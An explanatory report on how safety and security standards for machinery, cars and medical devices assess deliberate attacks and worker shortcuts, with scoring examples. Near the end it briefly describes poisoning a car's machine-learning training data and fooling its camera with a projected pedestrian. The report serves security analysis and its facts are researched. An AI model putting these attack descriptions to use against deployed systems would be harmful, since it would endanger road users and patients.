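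Designers assess the risk of bypassing by judging workers' incentive to do it, rather than by using a failure rate. Even without records of past bypassing, a designer can predict that operators will tape over a switch if they cannot otherwise clean the machine. The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION describes a procedure in which the designer breaks each job into tasks, decides which tasks need a protective device and asks 11 questions about incentives. The first is whether defeating the safeguard would make the job easier.

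DGUV considers a machine unsafe if workers have a strong incentive to defeat its safeguards, and says that companies must not operate such a machine. This makes the manufacturer and the employer responsible as well as the worker. DGUV's research institute surveyed nearly 850 safety professionals between 2020 and 2022 and found that supervisors tolerate the defeat of safeguards more often than expected. Where managers tolerated it, respondents also reported more defeated safeguards and more accidents. The survey collected opinions, and a correlation does not prove that tolerance causes accidents, but the results suggest that managers contribute to the problem as well as individual workers.

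### A guard that must open for every jam

Jams are a common reason for reaching into a machine. *The Machine Operator's Jammed-Feedstock-Clearing Task* (2001), an American paper, cites a finding by Backstrom and Doos that about 25% of injuries involving automated machinery followed a disturbance in the flow of material.

Suppose a packaging machine jams 20 times in an eight-hour shift. Pulling out the crushed carton takes 15 seconds. The operator must also wait for the moving parts to stop and the door to unlock, then close the door and restart the machine, which takes another 105 seconds. The guard therefore adds 35 minutes of downtime (20 × 105 seconds), about 7% of the shift.

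The operator clears 4,400 jams over 220 shifts a year. If the interlock failed to stop the machine once in every 1,000 openings, the operator would reach towards moving parts about four times a year. With a spare actuator taped to the switch, the operator could do so 4,400 times, however reliable the switch is. If one such reach in 100,000 causes an injury, an operator would work for about 23 years, on average, before getting hurt, and would have good reason to think the shortcut safe. But a company with 50 of these machines, each running one shift a day, would have about two injuries a year.

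ISO's draft directs the designer to change the machine itself first. Better feeding equipment that cut jams from 20 to 2 per shift would reduce the time lost to the guard to three and a half minutes. Diagnostics that show where the carton is stuck would save more time. A guard held on by screws would be a poor choice here, because the draft warns that workers who often need access may not put it back.

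If the operator has to move the machine to free the carton, the designer can provide a special control mode that lets the machine run with the door open, but only at reduced speed or in small steps, and only while the operator holds down a control. This mode disables all the others, and touching a sensor cannot start a movement. According to an amendment to ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks, alternative modes can remove the temptation to defeat an interlock (ISO (2007)). IBF Solutions, a company that sells machinery safety software, also lists missing special modes among the causes of defeat.

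If an incentive remains, the designer makes defeat harder. ISO's public contents list for the 2024 edition of ISO 14119 includes a clause on minimising the motivation to defeat, followed by additional measures against defeat. The safety magazine SHP describes several such measures from an earlier edition: blocking access to the interlock, coding the actuator so that substitutes do not work, and testing regularly for defeat. On the packaging machine, for example, the controller could block a restart after a jam unless it had registered the door opening and closing. *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an account by the interlock maker Fortress Safety, adds that designers may use uncoded non-contact switches only where they can expect nobody to defeat them. Fortress Safety also reports that ISO 13849-1, the standard on the safety-related parts of machine controls, gained requirements in 2023 on the motivation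 to defeat safety functions.

An operator has physical access, tools, knowledge of the machine and a whole shift to work in, which is more than many attackers have. A determined operator will probably get past a coded switch. Designers can still prevent bypassing by removing the operator's reason for it, for example by making the machine quicker to restart. A quicker restart would not discourage someone who wants to cause an injury or extort money.

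### Which acts the attack standard leaves out

IEC TS 63074 applies IEC 62443 to the control systems that keep machines safe, concentrating on malicious actions. Its scope, as given in IEC's public preview, excludes intentional manipulation of hardware, such as rewiring or exchanging components, and foreseeable misuse, such as a physical bypass. A note in the scope, reproduced by BSI, refers readers to IEC 62443 for attacks that affect only productivity, performance or quality.

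The table of contents includes remote access, wireless communication, portable devices and "attack through direct physical connection". The document therefore seems to cover an intruder who plugs a laptop into the machine, but it does not cover one who cuts a wire.

| Act | ISO 12100 (2025 draft) and ISO 14119 | IEC TS 63074 |
|---|---|---|
| An operator tapes a spare actuator to a door switch to save time | Yes | No, physical bypass |
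| A technician raises a speed limit in the safety software to avoid stoppages | Yes, in ISO 12100 | Outside the focus on malice |
| An intruder changes the safety program remotely or with a plugged-in laptop | Yes, in ISO 12100, as a cyber threat | Yes |
| An employee rewires an interlock to injure a colleague | No, illegal misuse | No, hardware manipulation |

None of these documents cover the employee who rewires the interlock. ISO's draft excludes from the risk assessment any misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable, except for cyber threats that could affect safety. ISO 14119 addresses defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Measures against shortcuts, such as hiding the switch, would still hinder this employee, but designers do not have to consider how well those measures protect against sabotage.

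There are practical reasons for leaving out physical tampering. A saboteur has to be on site and usually affects one machine, while an attack on software can reach every machine of the same model. Employers can also prevent tampering with locks and supervision, which a machine designer does not control. But the boundary is awkward, because replacing a sensor with one altered to transmit false readings counts as exchanging a component, even though it may have the same effect as falsifying the data.

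The word "illegal" in ISO's draft is also a problem because taping over a door switch may break workplace safety law. If it does, the exclusion, read literally, would cover the same shortcuts whose incentives designers are supposed to assess under the draft. The committee presumably meant to exclude crimes such as sabotage, and could state that in the draft.

### The EU duty to protect against corruption

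The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, starts to apply on 20 January 2027, as the testing company Intertek (2025) notes. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III requires protection against "corruption", meaning unwanted changes to hardware, software or data that matter for safety. The requirement covers both accidental and intentional corruption, so it includes changes made by either the technician or the intruder in the table.

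IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* summarises the main requirements. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not cause a dangerous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of lawful or unlawful interference with its software and of changes to the software or its configuration. This evidence would help investigators tell tampering from a breakdown, a distinction Schneider apparently failed to make after the first TRITON shutdown.

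CENELEC is preparing a harmonised standard, EN 50742, to support Section 1.1.9 and related requirements on control systems. It invited comments on a draft from December 2025 to 27 February 2026. By 5 October 2026 the final draft had gone to a formal vote, according to IBF Solutions. If the Commission has not published the standard's reference in the Official Journal by 20 January, manufacturers will have to show in some other way that they meet the duty.

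The December 2025 draft from CENELEC covers both accidental and malicious corruption, and its scope includes hardware that can transmit signals or data and could influence safety. It would probably cover the doctored sensor, but it is less clear whether it would cover a wire across a simple door switch. Manufacturers can choose between two approaches. One builds on IEC 62443. The other, for manufacturers who have not used that series, has its own grades, called safety-related security levels (SRSLs).

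According to IBF Solutions, a manufacturer chooses the grade by rating how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time the attacker would have. Together these ratings give an "attack potential", which determines the grade for each safety function, from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 for the highest potential. An annex works through examples including a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane.

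CENELEC's introduction states that the probability of a malicious attempt "cannot be predicted", so manufacturers can assess the risk only by its impact on functional safety. IBF Solutions nevertheless describes SRSL3 as meaning a highly probable or almost guaranteed attack. The ratings do not justify that description, because they indicate how easily an attack could succeed if somebody tried, and give little indication of whether anyone will try. A worker's shortcut is easier to predict, because the designer can observe the job that creates the incentive to take it.

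The introduction also states that vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards, and ISO's draft says the same of cybersecurity breaches. This is true only if the original hazard list covers everything the machine can physically do. Suppose software limits a robot arm to half of its reach, so the designer lists no crushing hazard in the other half. An intruder who removes the limit exposes people there to a hazard the assessment missed. To catch such hazards, designers would have to analyse the machine as if it had no software limits.

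The draft does not address the user's role or apply to machines installed before its publication. IBF Solutions notes that machines often last 20 years or more and that new vulnerabilities will appear during that time. The manufacturer can design a safe way to install updates, but somebody at the factory still has to install them.

### AI safety components after the 2026 amendments

A machine can use AI for a safety function, such as stopping a saw when a camera system recognises a hand. The original AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, would have made high-risk systems of this kind meet its own requirements as well as those for machinery. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machinery.

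The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those on cybersecurity. The additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers that follow harmonised standards written for the AI Act are presumed to conform with the machinery requirements on high-risk AI.

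From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, the general duty against corruption will cover the saw's camera system. That duty is better suited to attacks that alter the installed software than to tampering with the training data before the manufacturer built the system.

The draft of ISO 12100 also lists "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" among the reasons a machine may malfunction, alongside design errors, failed components and cybersecurity breaches. The designer has to consider this behaviour as a malfunction that involves no attacker.

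## Cars: separate standards for faults, design limits and attackers

If a car on a motorway brakes hard for no reason the driver can see and the car behind runs into it, the cause could be a short circuit in the brake controller, a camera system that mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, or an intruder who sent a false command over the car's mobile connection. The car industry deals with these causes in separate standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but misjudge the road, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attackers.

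### A fault in the brakes: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Engineers list the ways in which a function could malfunction, consider the driving situations in which that would matter, and rate each combination on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E0 (an incredible situation) to E4 (one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time)
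- controllability, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (fewer than nine in ten of the people involved could avoid the harm)

Together the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the three digits produces the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower, or any rating is 0, ordinary quality management is enough.

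Unintended hard braking at 120 km/h with traffic close behind can kill people (S3). Cars spend much of their time on fast roads (E4), and the driver behind has little chance of stopping in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the brakes need ASIL D protection against this malfunction. An analyst who believed that nine in ten following drivers would stop in time would choose C2, which lowers the requirement to ASIL C.

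For ASIL D, the target for random hardware failures that could cause the event is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one in 100 million hours. This is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 for functions that operate continuously. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year total 300 million hours, so the target allows up to three such failures a year across the fleet. As with a SIL, the figure excludes design mistakes.

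The exposure rating assumes that the fault and the driving situation coincide by chance. Suppose an engineer assesses hard braking on an icy bend, which takes up less than 1% of driving time (E2). Severity and controllability keep their highest ratings, but the total falls to 8, or ASIL B. The lower total is reasonable for a short circuit, which is no more likely on an icy bend than anywhere else.

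### A working system that misjudges the road: ISO 21448

In the second version of the crash, the camera delivers a clear picture, the processor runs without error and the software follows its specification, but it classifies the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in 2022, covers such hazards. It calls the weakness in the system a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it, here the shadow, a triggering condition.

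Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazardous ones, for example by requiring the radar to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard. They look for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. Nobody can list every scenario a car will meet, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose the developer sets a limit of one false emergency braking per million kilometres. If the test cars have no such event, they must drive about three million kilometres before the developer can be 95% confident of meeting the limit. At exactly one event per million kilometres, the chance of seeing none in three million is e⁻³, or about 5%. This calculation assumes that the test roads resemble the roads customers use.

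An attacker can make that assumption false by projecting the outline of a pedestrian onto the road at night. Ordinary traffic contains almost no such scenes, so even three million incident-free kilometres provide little evidence about them. The attacker can also repeat the projection whenever a suitable car comes past. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers, such as relying on a driving aid where it does not work, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

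*Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, lists 15 methods that developers can choose from, including the analyses for faults, design limits and attacks. The guide defines risk as the combination of an event's probability and its consequences, whereas the definition in ISO/SAE 21434 does not include probability.

### The Jeep that two researchers controlled from a distance

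In July 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it near St Louis. They got in through the mobile connection of its entertainment unit, rewrote the software on a chip in that unit and sent commands over the car's internal network. They cut power to the wheels on a motorway and later disabled the brakes at low speed in an empty lot. Within days Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to fix the software.

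Other researchers had already broken into cars remotely. *Likelihoods of Threats to Connected Vehicles*, a 2014 survey by ben Othmane, Fernando and colleagues, describes demonstrations in 2011 on an American sedan through its mobile connection, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It also describes a common assumption in the industry that an attacker needed physical access to the car. The Jeep case made that assumption hard to defend in public, because the news reported an attack on a named model and the manufacturer had to pay for a recall although it knew of no injuries.

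If those 1.4 million vehicles each drove 300 hours a year, the ASIL D target would allow about four hardware failures a year, at unrelated times and places. But an attacker could use one method on thousands of the vehicles in the same minute.

The attack also required no broken component. Messages on the CAN bus, the most common type of internal network, carry no proof of who sent them, so a brake controller that acts on a forged message is working as designed.

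### How ISO/SAE 21434 analyses a threat

ISO and SAE published their joint standard, ISO/SAE 21434, in August 2021. The public preview of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines an attack as a "set of deliberate actions to realize a threat scenario" and an attacker as a person, group or organisation that carries one out. This definition covers both a teenager and a government. The standard has analysts examine each route an attacker could take and rate how easy it would be, a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). IEC 62443 instead grades protection by the type of attacker.

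Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, explain it with the braking example:

1. **Assets.** The analysts list what is worth protecting, such as the messages that command the brakes, and the property that matters, here the integrity of those messages. They then describe what could happen if that property is lost: the car brakes fully at high speed and another vehicle hits it.
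2. **Threat scenarios.** They identify how this could come about. Somebody forges messages to the brake controller.
3. **Impact.** They rate the harm to road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.
4. **Attack paths.** They work out the steps that lead from a point of entry to the forged message. They can start from the threat and reason backwards, or start from known weaknesses and reason forwards.
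5. **Feasibility.** They rate each path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat, the easiest one usually counts.
6. **Risk value.** They combine impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.

The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it with someone else or retain it. Removing the mobile connection would avoid this risk, and requiring brake messages to carry a cryptographic code would reduce it.

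ISO/SAE 21434 takes the safety part of its impact rating from ISO 26262, the only document it lists as containing part of its own requirements. An S3 injury counts as severe impact, so safety and security engineers can agree on how bad the crash would be. The safety engineer then considers exposure, which is how often the car is in a dangerous situation. The security analyst replaces exposure with feasibility, which is how easily somebody could carry out the attack.

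The change makes sense because an attacker can choose the situation. Malicious software with access to the car's position and thermometer could wait for the icy bend, and the low exposure that reduced the requirement to ASIL B would then give no protection. *C-TAR* (Abdelsalam, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives a more practical reason for rating the attacker's effort: the probability of most threats is hard to quantify. Whether effort can stand in for probability is a separate dispute.

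Controllability has no settled place in the new scheme. EVITA, a European research project whose method predates the standard, kept it as a third factor whenever an attack could injure people. HEAVENS, a later method, omits it, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs. The choice matters only for cars with a driver. One reason to include controllability is that the driver may be able to correct a slight pull on the steering, whether a fault or an attacker caused it. But an intruder who controls the brakes may also be able to disable the warning lights that would prompt the driver to act.

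### Scoring a remote attack

ISO/SAE 21434 leaves companies free to choose how they rate feasibility and offers three example methods in an annex. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, adds up points for five things the attacker needs. More points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, print the values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
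| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Access (window of opportunity) | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several such items 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

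In an attack like the one on the Jeep, an expert might buy a car of the same model, spend five months finding a way through the entertainment unit to the internal network, and learn which messages operate the brakes. The expert needs a laptop but no secret documents, and can reach the victim's car over the mobile network at any time. The attack scores 17 for time, 6 for expertise and 0 for each of the other three factors, for a total of 23, which is rated low feasibility.

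If the expert publishes the method, a reasonably skilled person can repeat it within a week, which scores 1 for time and 3 for expertise. The total drops to 4, and feasibility becomes high. For a severe impact, the standard's example table gives a risk value of 3 at low feasibility and 5 at high feasibility, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). The security risk therefore rises from the middle of the scale to the top, even though the car is unchanged and its ASIL D brakes are as reliable as before.

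Small differences of opinion have a similar effect. An analyst who thinks the expert would need only a month gives 4 points for time instead of 17, which reduces the total to 10 and changes the rating from low to high, skipping medium. An analyst who thinks the work requires both a radio specialist and a brake specialist gives 8 points for expertise instead of 6, which raises the total to 25 and changes the rating from low to very low.

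The other two example methods give different answers again. The simplest considers only where the attacker has to be, and rates every attack over a network as high. The remaining one borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used way of grading software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

Here V is the attacker's location, C is the complexity of the attack, P is the access rights it requires and U is whether it needs a user's help. For a complex attack over a network, with no access rights and no help from the driver, the formula gives 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 2.2, which counts as medium. The same attack is therefore rated high, medium or low depending on which example the company follows, and the company can comply with the standard using any of them.

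### Attackers with physical access

The differences are greater for attacks that require the attacker to touch the car's electronics. Breier and Hou show that the location method rates all of these as very low. So does the CVSS formula, because its highest result for physical access is 0.91 and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under both methods, a controller with an open test port gets the same rating as one whose keys are stored in a hardened chip.

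The attack-potential method can tell those two controllers apart, but its rating of a single attack can vary with who the analysts assume is carrying it out and when. Breier and Hou consider an electromagnetic pulse that makes a controller skip its check on a software update, after which an attacker could load altered software. This attack receives all four possible ratings. The first person to develop it needs months and scores 27 (very low), while someone who follows published instructions, working on a spare part from a scrapyard, scores 11 (high). A workshop employee with limited time scores 15 (medium), and a stranger who has to remove and replace the part unnoticed scores 21 (low).

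Safety certification gives less protection against deliberate attack than a buyer might expect. Many ASIL D processors have two cores that run the same program in lockstep, so that the chip can detect a fault in either. Breier and Hou cite experiments that defeated such processors by deliberately inducing faults, and say basic equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage costs tens of dollars. The voting processors in the system attacked by TRITON had a similar limitation.

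The paper also examines ten published attacks on car components from 2008 to 2025. All ten needed physical access at some stage, so two of the three example methods would have rated the feasibility of every one as very low. In eight, researchers obtained keys or software shared by many vehicles, or defeated a check on which other protections depended. An attacker who had one brief session with a spare part could then prepare remote attacks on cars they never touch. The ten attacks were selected for the paper and all succeeded, so they cannot show how many components would have resisted.

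Breier and Hou propose that analysts should normally assume an attacker who can follow published instructions, and that a manufacturer should get no credit for a component's resistance without evidence. If a successful attack could spread to other cars and cause major harm, that evidence would have to be a test result, because a supplier's description of a protection does not show how strong it is. These rules would make ratings more cautious and probably more uniform, although Breier and Hou have not yet tested whether separate teams would reach the same ratings.

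The attacker may also be the car's owner, who can work on it in a garage for as long as necessary, so access scores 0. An owner who disables a speed limiter, like the factory worker who tapes over a door switch, does not want to hurt anyone. But the standard rates harm to road users, including pedestrians, so analysts have to count the owner as an attacker when the damage falls on others. Breier and Hou remark that people easily overlook this case.

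Cars also depend on equipment that their makers do not control. A roadside camera might warn an approaching car of a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, and a false warning would make the car brake. The car's manufacturer cannot rate how hard it would be to attack somebody else's camera, so Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer write down the difficulty it assumes, factor by factor. The two systems can safely work together only if the camera's own analysis shows that every relevant attack is at least that hard, and they can fail this test even if each is secure on its own terms.

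### How far analysts agree

The survey by ben Othmane and colleagues is unusual in having several experts rate the same threats. Nine security experts assessed seven threats, using the five factors that ISO/SAE 21434 later adopted in its example. One threat was disabling the brakes in a moving car or applying them when the driver did not expect it. When the scores were sorted into five bands, two experts' ratings of the brake threat came out as "almost impossible", six as "very unlikely" and one as "unlikely".

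That is fair agreement for nine people, but the experts differed more about what attackers can do. On a scale from 0 to 5, their ratings of whether someone could remotely inject messages into a car's network averaged 2.3, with a standard deviation of 1.06. Each verbal category is one point wide, so a typical expert's rating was about one category away from the average.

The study also shows that agreement can be misleading. Less than a year after its publication, Miller and Valasek remotely disabled a Jeep's brakes. One success does not prove that the "very unlikely" rating was wrong, but the rating described the difficulty of an attack more than its probability. The study had no records of past attacks, so it set the frequency factor to 1, on the argument that anyone who had invested in the means to attack would eventually do so. It still concluded that such attacks were "real threats for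 the society", which most readers would not infer from "very unlikely".

Evidence from companies that use the standard is less precise but suggests greater disagreement. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) describe how hard it was to rate feasibility realistically and consistently in their first months with the standard. According to Breier and Hou, they found that analysts understood the access factor in very different ways. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023), which drew on discussions with practitioners in at least seven car companies, lists inconsistent evaluation and the supply chain as the two main sources of trouble. A supplier and its customer may analyse the same component with different templates, and they may share as little as possible because a list of feasible attacks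 is useful to an attacker.

Safety ratings have this weakness too. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, cite a workshop in which experts' experience and cultural biases influenced hazard ratings under ISO 26262. The choice between C2 and C3 in the braking example is the sort of judgement on which people differ. An ASIL at least leads to a hardware target that engineers can compare with failure records, but they have no such check on a feasibility rating until somebody attempts the attack. Benyahya and colleagues want analyses to state how confident the experts were. This would show readers which ratings have little evidence behind them, though it would not make the ratings more accurate.

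### UN Regulation 155 and the years after the sale

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155, which the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted in 2020, gave it force. In countries that apply the regulation, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the manufacturer now needs a certified cybersecurity management system to get that approval. This system is a set of procedures for finding, assessing and handling cyber risks from design to the end of a vehicle's life. The manufacturer must renew the certificate every three years. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use type approval, so its main legal tool is still the recall.

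The manufacturer must also assess the risks of the particular vehicle. An annex to the regulation lists threats to consider, including test ports left over from development and the extraction of cryptographic keys. The list therefore covers physical attacks, even though two of the standard's example methods rate them as very low. Grimm and colleagues report that guidance from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe treats the ISO/SAE standard as a good way to show at least partial compliance. The standard cannot show full compliance, partly because it excludes servers outside the vehicle, which the regulation's list of threats includes.

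Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep the risk assessment current. Grimm and colleagues found that ISO/SAE 21434 gives little instruction on how to do this. The standard places the analysis in the concept phase and mentions only in a note that companies can update threat scenarios when they evaluate new information.

Grimm and colleagues also found a gap in how the standard handles incidents. Under the standard, a company starts its incident response from within its procedure for handling vulnerabilities, so it must first know of a weakness. Suppose forty cars of one model brake for no apparent reason on the same afternoon, and nobody yet knows whether the cause is a batch of bad chips, low sun on a camera or an intruder. If it is an intruder, the company urgently needs to cut the connection and can look for the flaw later. Grimm and colleagues therefore want companies to be able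 to start incident response directly, as IT departments do.

### Which editions apply

ISO 26262 is in its second edition, published in 2018, and ISO is preparing a third. The VDA guide of November 2025 still relies on the 2018 text. ISO/SAE 21434 remains in its first edition, which Breier and Hou analysed in October 2026. At that time a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, was about to appear. It develops the standard's cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how thoroughly a company must work, and introduces "targeted attack feasibility", the rating a component should have once its protections are in place. A manufacturer could then require a supplier to keep the feasibility of forging braking commands at "low" or below. Such targets resemble the target levels of IEC 62443, but any inconsistency in the feasibility ratings would also affect them.

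### Attacks on a car's AI components

The system that mistook a shadow for an obstacle probably uses machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, has covered such components since December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its public scope lists three causes of unsafe behaviour: random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", meaning outputs that are not good enough even though the software runs correctly. The list does not include attacks, so a manufacturer has to use ISO/SAE 21434 to analyse an AI component that somebody has manipulated.

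That works well for some attacks. If an intruder replaces the car's trained model with an altered one, the model is an asset that has lost its integrity, and analysts can trace and score the attack path as they would for a forged message.

Poisoned training data fits these standards less easily. An attacker can slip mislabelled pictures into the training set on the developer's computers, perhaps years before anyone builds the car. According to its preview, ISO/SAE 21434 allows companies to consider systems outside the vehicle but excludes them from its scope, and a training server seems to be such a system. The standard still calls for companies to show that their tools do not harm cybersecurity, which may cover part of the problem if a company counts its training software as a tool.

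The projected pedestrian is even harder to classify, because nobody has entered the car's electronics. ISO 21448 covers a camera system that misreads a scene, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. Analysts using ISO/SAE 21434 could treat the camera's data as an asset and the projection as an attack on its integrity, but Breier and Hou note that deceiving a sensor needs its own interpretation of feasibility. A feasibility rating is a single value, and Breier and Hou also cite work on machine-learning models for automated driving in which Schröder and Breier concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort.

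## Medical devices: from probability of failure to ease of exploitation

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. It can deliver an overdose if a valve wears out, the software contains a mistake, or somebody sends it a forged command over the hospital network. Manufacturers assess the risk of a worn valve by estimating how often it will fail and how badly that could injure patients. For a forged command, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants to know how easily somebody could send it.

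### From hazard to harm in ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the general standard on risk management for medical devices. The current edition dates from 2019, and ISO confirmed it in March 2025, according to the catalogue entry for ISO (2019). The public preview of ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) contains the definitions, which fit the pump as follows:

- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, here the opioid painkiller in the pump.
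- A **hazardous situation** is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The patient is connected to the pump and the drug is flowing too fast.
- **Harm** is injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The patient stops breathing.
- **Risk** is the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity.

ISO 14971 does not require manufacturers to multiply probability by severity, though people often describe risk that way. Many manufacturers use a chart of probability levels against severity levels and decide which combinations they will accept. The standard requires objective criteria for this decision but does not set acceptable levels.

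The probability can be split into two steps, as van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a paper by the Philips engineer who led the working group on the standard. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

Suppose a worn valve makes the pump run too fast in 1 of every 100,000 infusions. In 19 cases out of 20, a nurse or a breathing monitor catches the problem in time. The probability of serious injury is then P1 × P2 = 0.00001 × 0.05, or 1 in 2 million infusions. If hospitals use this model for 4 million infusions a year, the manufacturer should expect two serious injuries a year. A more durable valve would lower P1, and a flow sensor with an alarm would lower P2. Records from earlier pumps help estimate both.

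A software mistake has no wear rate, so its P1 is much harder to estimate. The standard's companion report, ISO/TR 24971, has separate headings for random faults, systematic faults, security vulnerabilities and risks whose probability cannot be estimated (ISO, 2020). Under IEC 62304, the standard on medical device software, manufacturers deciding how strictly to develop software must assume that it will fail. That leaves P2 and the severity, which doctors and nurses can still judge.

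### What a forged command does to the estimate

P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, is unusable for an attack because it depends on whether somebody decides to send the command. The manufacturer cannot predict that decision from the two injuries a year that worn valves cause.

An attacker can also raise P2, which was 1 in 20 in the example because staff usually notice an overdose. The attacker can wait until night, when fewer nurses are on the ward. If they can also silence the alarm and make the screen show the prescribed rate, P2 may approach 1. A manufacturer that relied on clinical experience with accidental overdoses would then underestimate the danger, even if it somehow knew how many attacks to expect.

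The manufacturer has to decide whether an attack is in scope before estimating anything. ISO 14971 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can be intentional. Van Vroonhoven writes that sabotage is usually excluded because nobody can reasonably foresee it, but calls this "not a fixed rule", since a manufacturer can foresee that hackers will break into systems. The 2019 edition partly settles the question by listing data and systems security among the risks its process covers.

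The forged command is therefore in scope, but a nurse who deliberately sets a lethal dose at the bedside probably is not. ISO's draft standard for machines makes much the same distinction. Although the harm to the patient would be the same, the exclusion is defensible because hospitals have their own controls on staff and opioids.

### A second risk process for security

In response, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body, created a separate risk process for security. Its technical report TIR57 (2016) applies the principles of ISO 14971 to threats against a device's confidentiality, integrity and availability, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A later report, TIR97, covers devices already on the market. In 2023 AAMI built on both reports in ANSI/AAMI SW96, *Standard for medical device security*, which TechNation (2023) describes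 as the first consensus standard with specific security requirements for a product's whole life. The standard's catalogue entry (AAMI, 2023) places this work "in the context of the safety risk management process" of ISO 14971.

The safety and security risk processes run side by side and exchange results. On an infusion pump, the security team might find that an intruder can change the flow rate. The safety team then rates the severity, because it knows what a tripled dose would do to a patient. If the safety team adds an alarm, the security team has to check that nobody can silence it remotely. Some security risks never reach the safety team because they can't injure anyone, such as the theft of data that would only embarrass the company.

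IEC 81001-5-1 (2021) adapts the part of IEC 62443 on how suppliers should develop products. It sets out security activities over the life of health software, including secure design, testing and updates. IEC TR 60601-4-5 (2021), a technical report, applies the security levels of IEC 62443 to individual devices, so a hospital could ask for a pump that withstands attackers of a given strength. These levels have the same limits for medical devices as they do in a chemical plant.

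In the United States, the FDA can "recognise" a standard, which lets manufacturers cite it as evidence when they apply to sell a device. Recognition does not make the standard compulsory. The FDA recognised TIR57 before AAMI had released it to the public. It recognised SW96 in November 2023 (AAMI, 2023) and, according to the American Hospital Association, said that the standard aligns with ISO 14971 (AHA, 2023).

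In the EU, the European version of ISO 14971 with its 2021 amendment is a harmonised standard under the Medical Device Regulation. The Commission has also asked the European standards bodies to prepare a harmonised version of IEC 81001-5-1. SW96, an American standard, is not harmonised in the EU. Japan has expected manufacturers to meet its national version of IEC 81001-5-1 since April 2024.

### What US law requires

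Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since 29 March 2023 to anyone who asks the FDA for permission to sell a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), interprets "can connect" broadly. A device with a USB port that technicians use only for servicing counts, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online.

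The manufacturer must provide:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including how it will disclose them
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, with patches throughout
- a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the software components in the device

The law requires manufacturers to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It doesn't set a number of days for either. Failure to comply with these duties is a prohibited act, but the guidance only makes recommendations, and a manufacturer may meet the law in another way.

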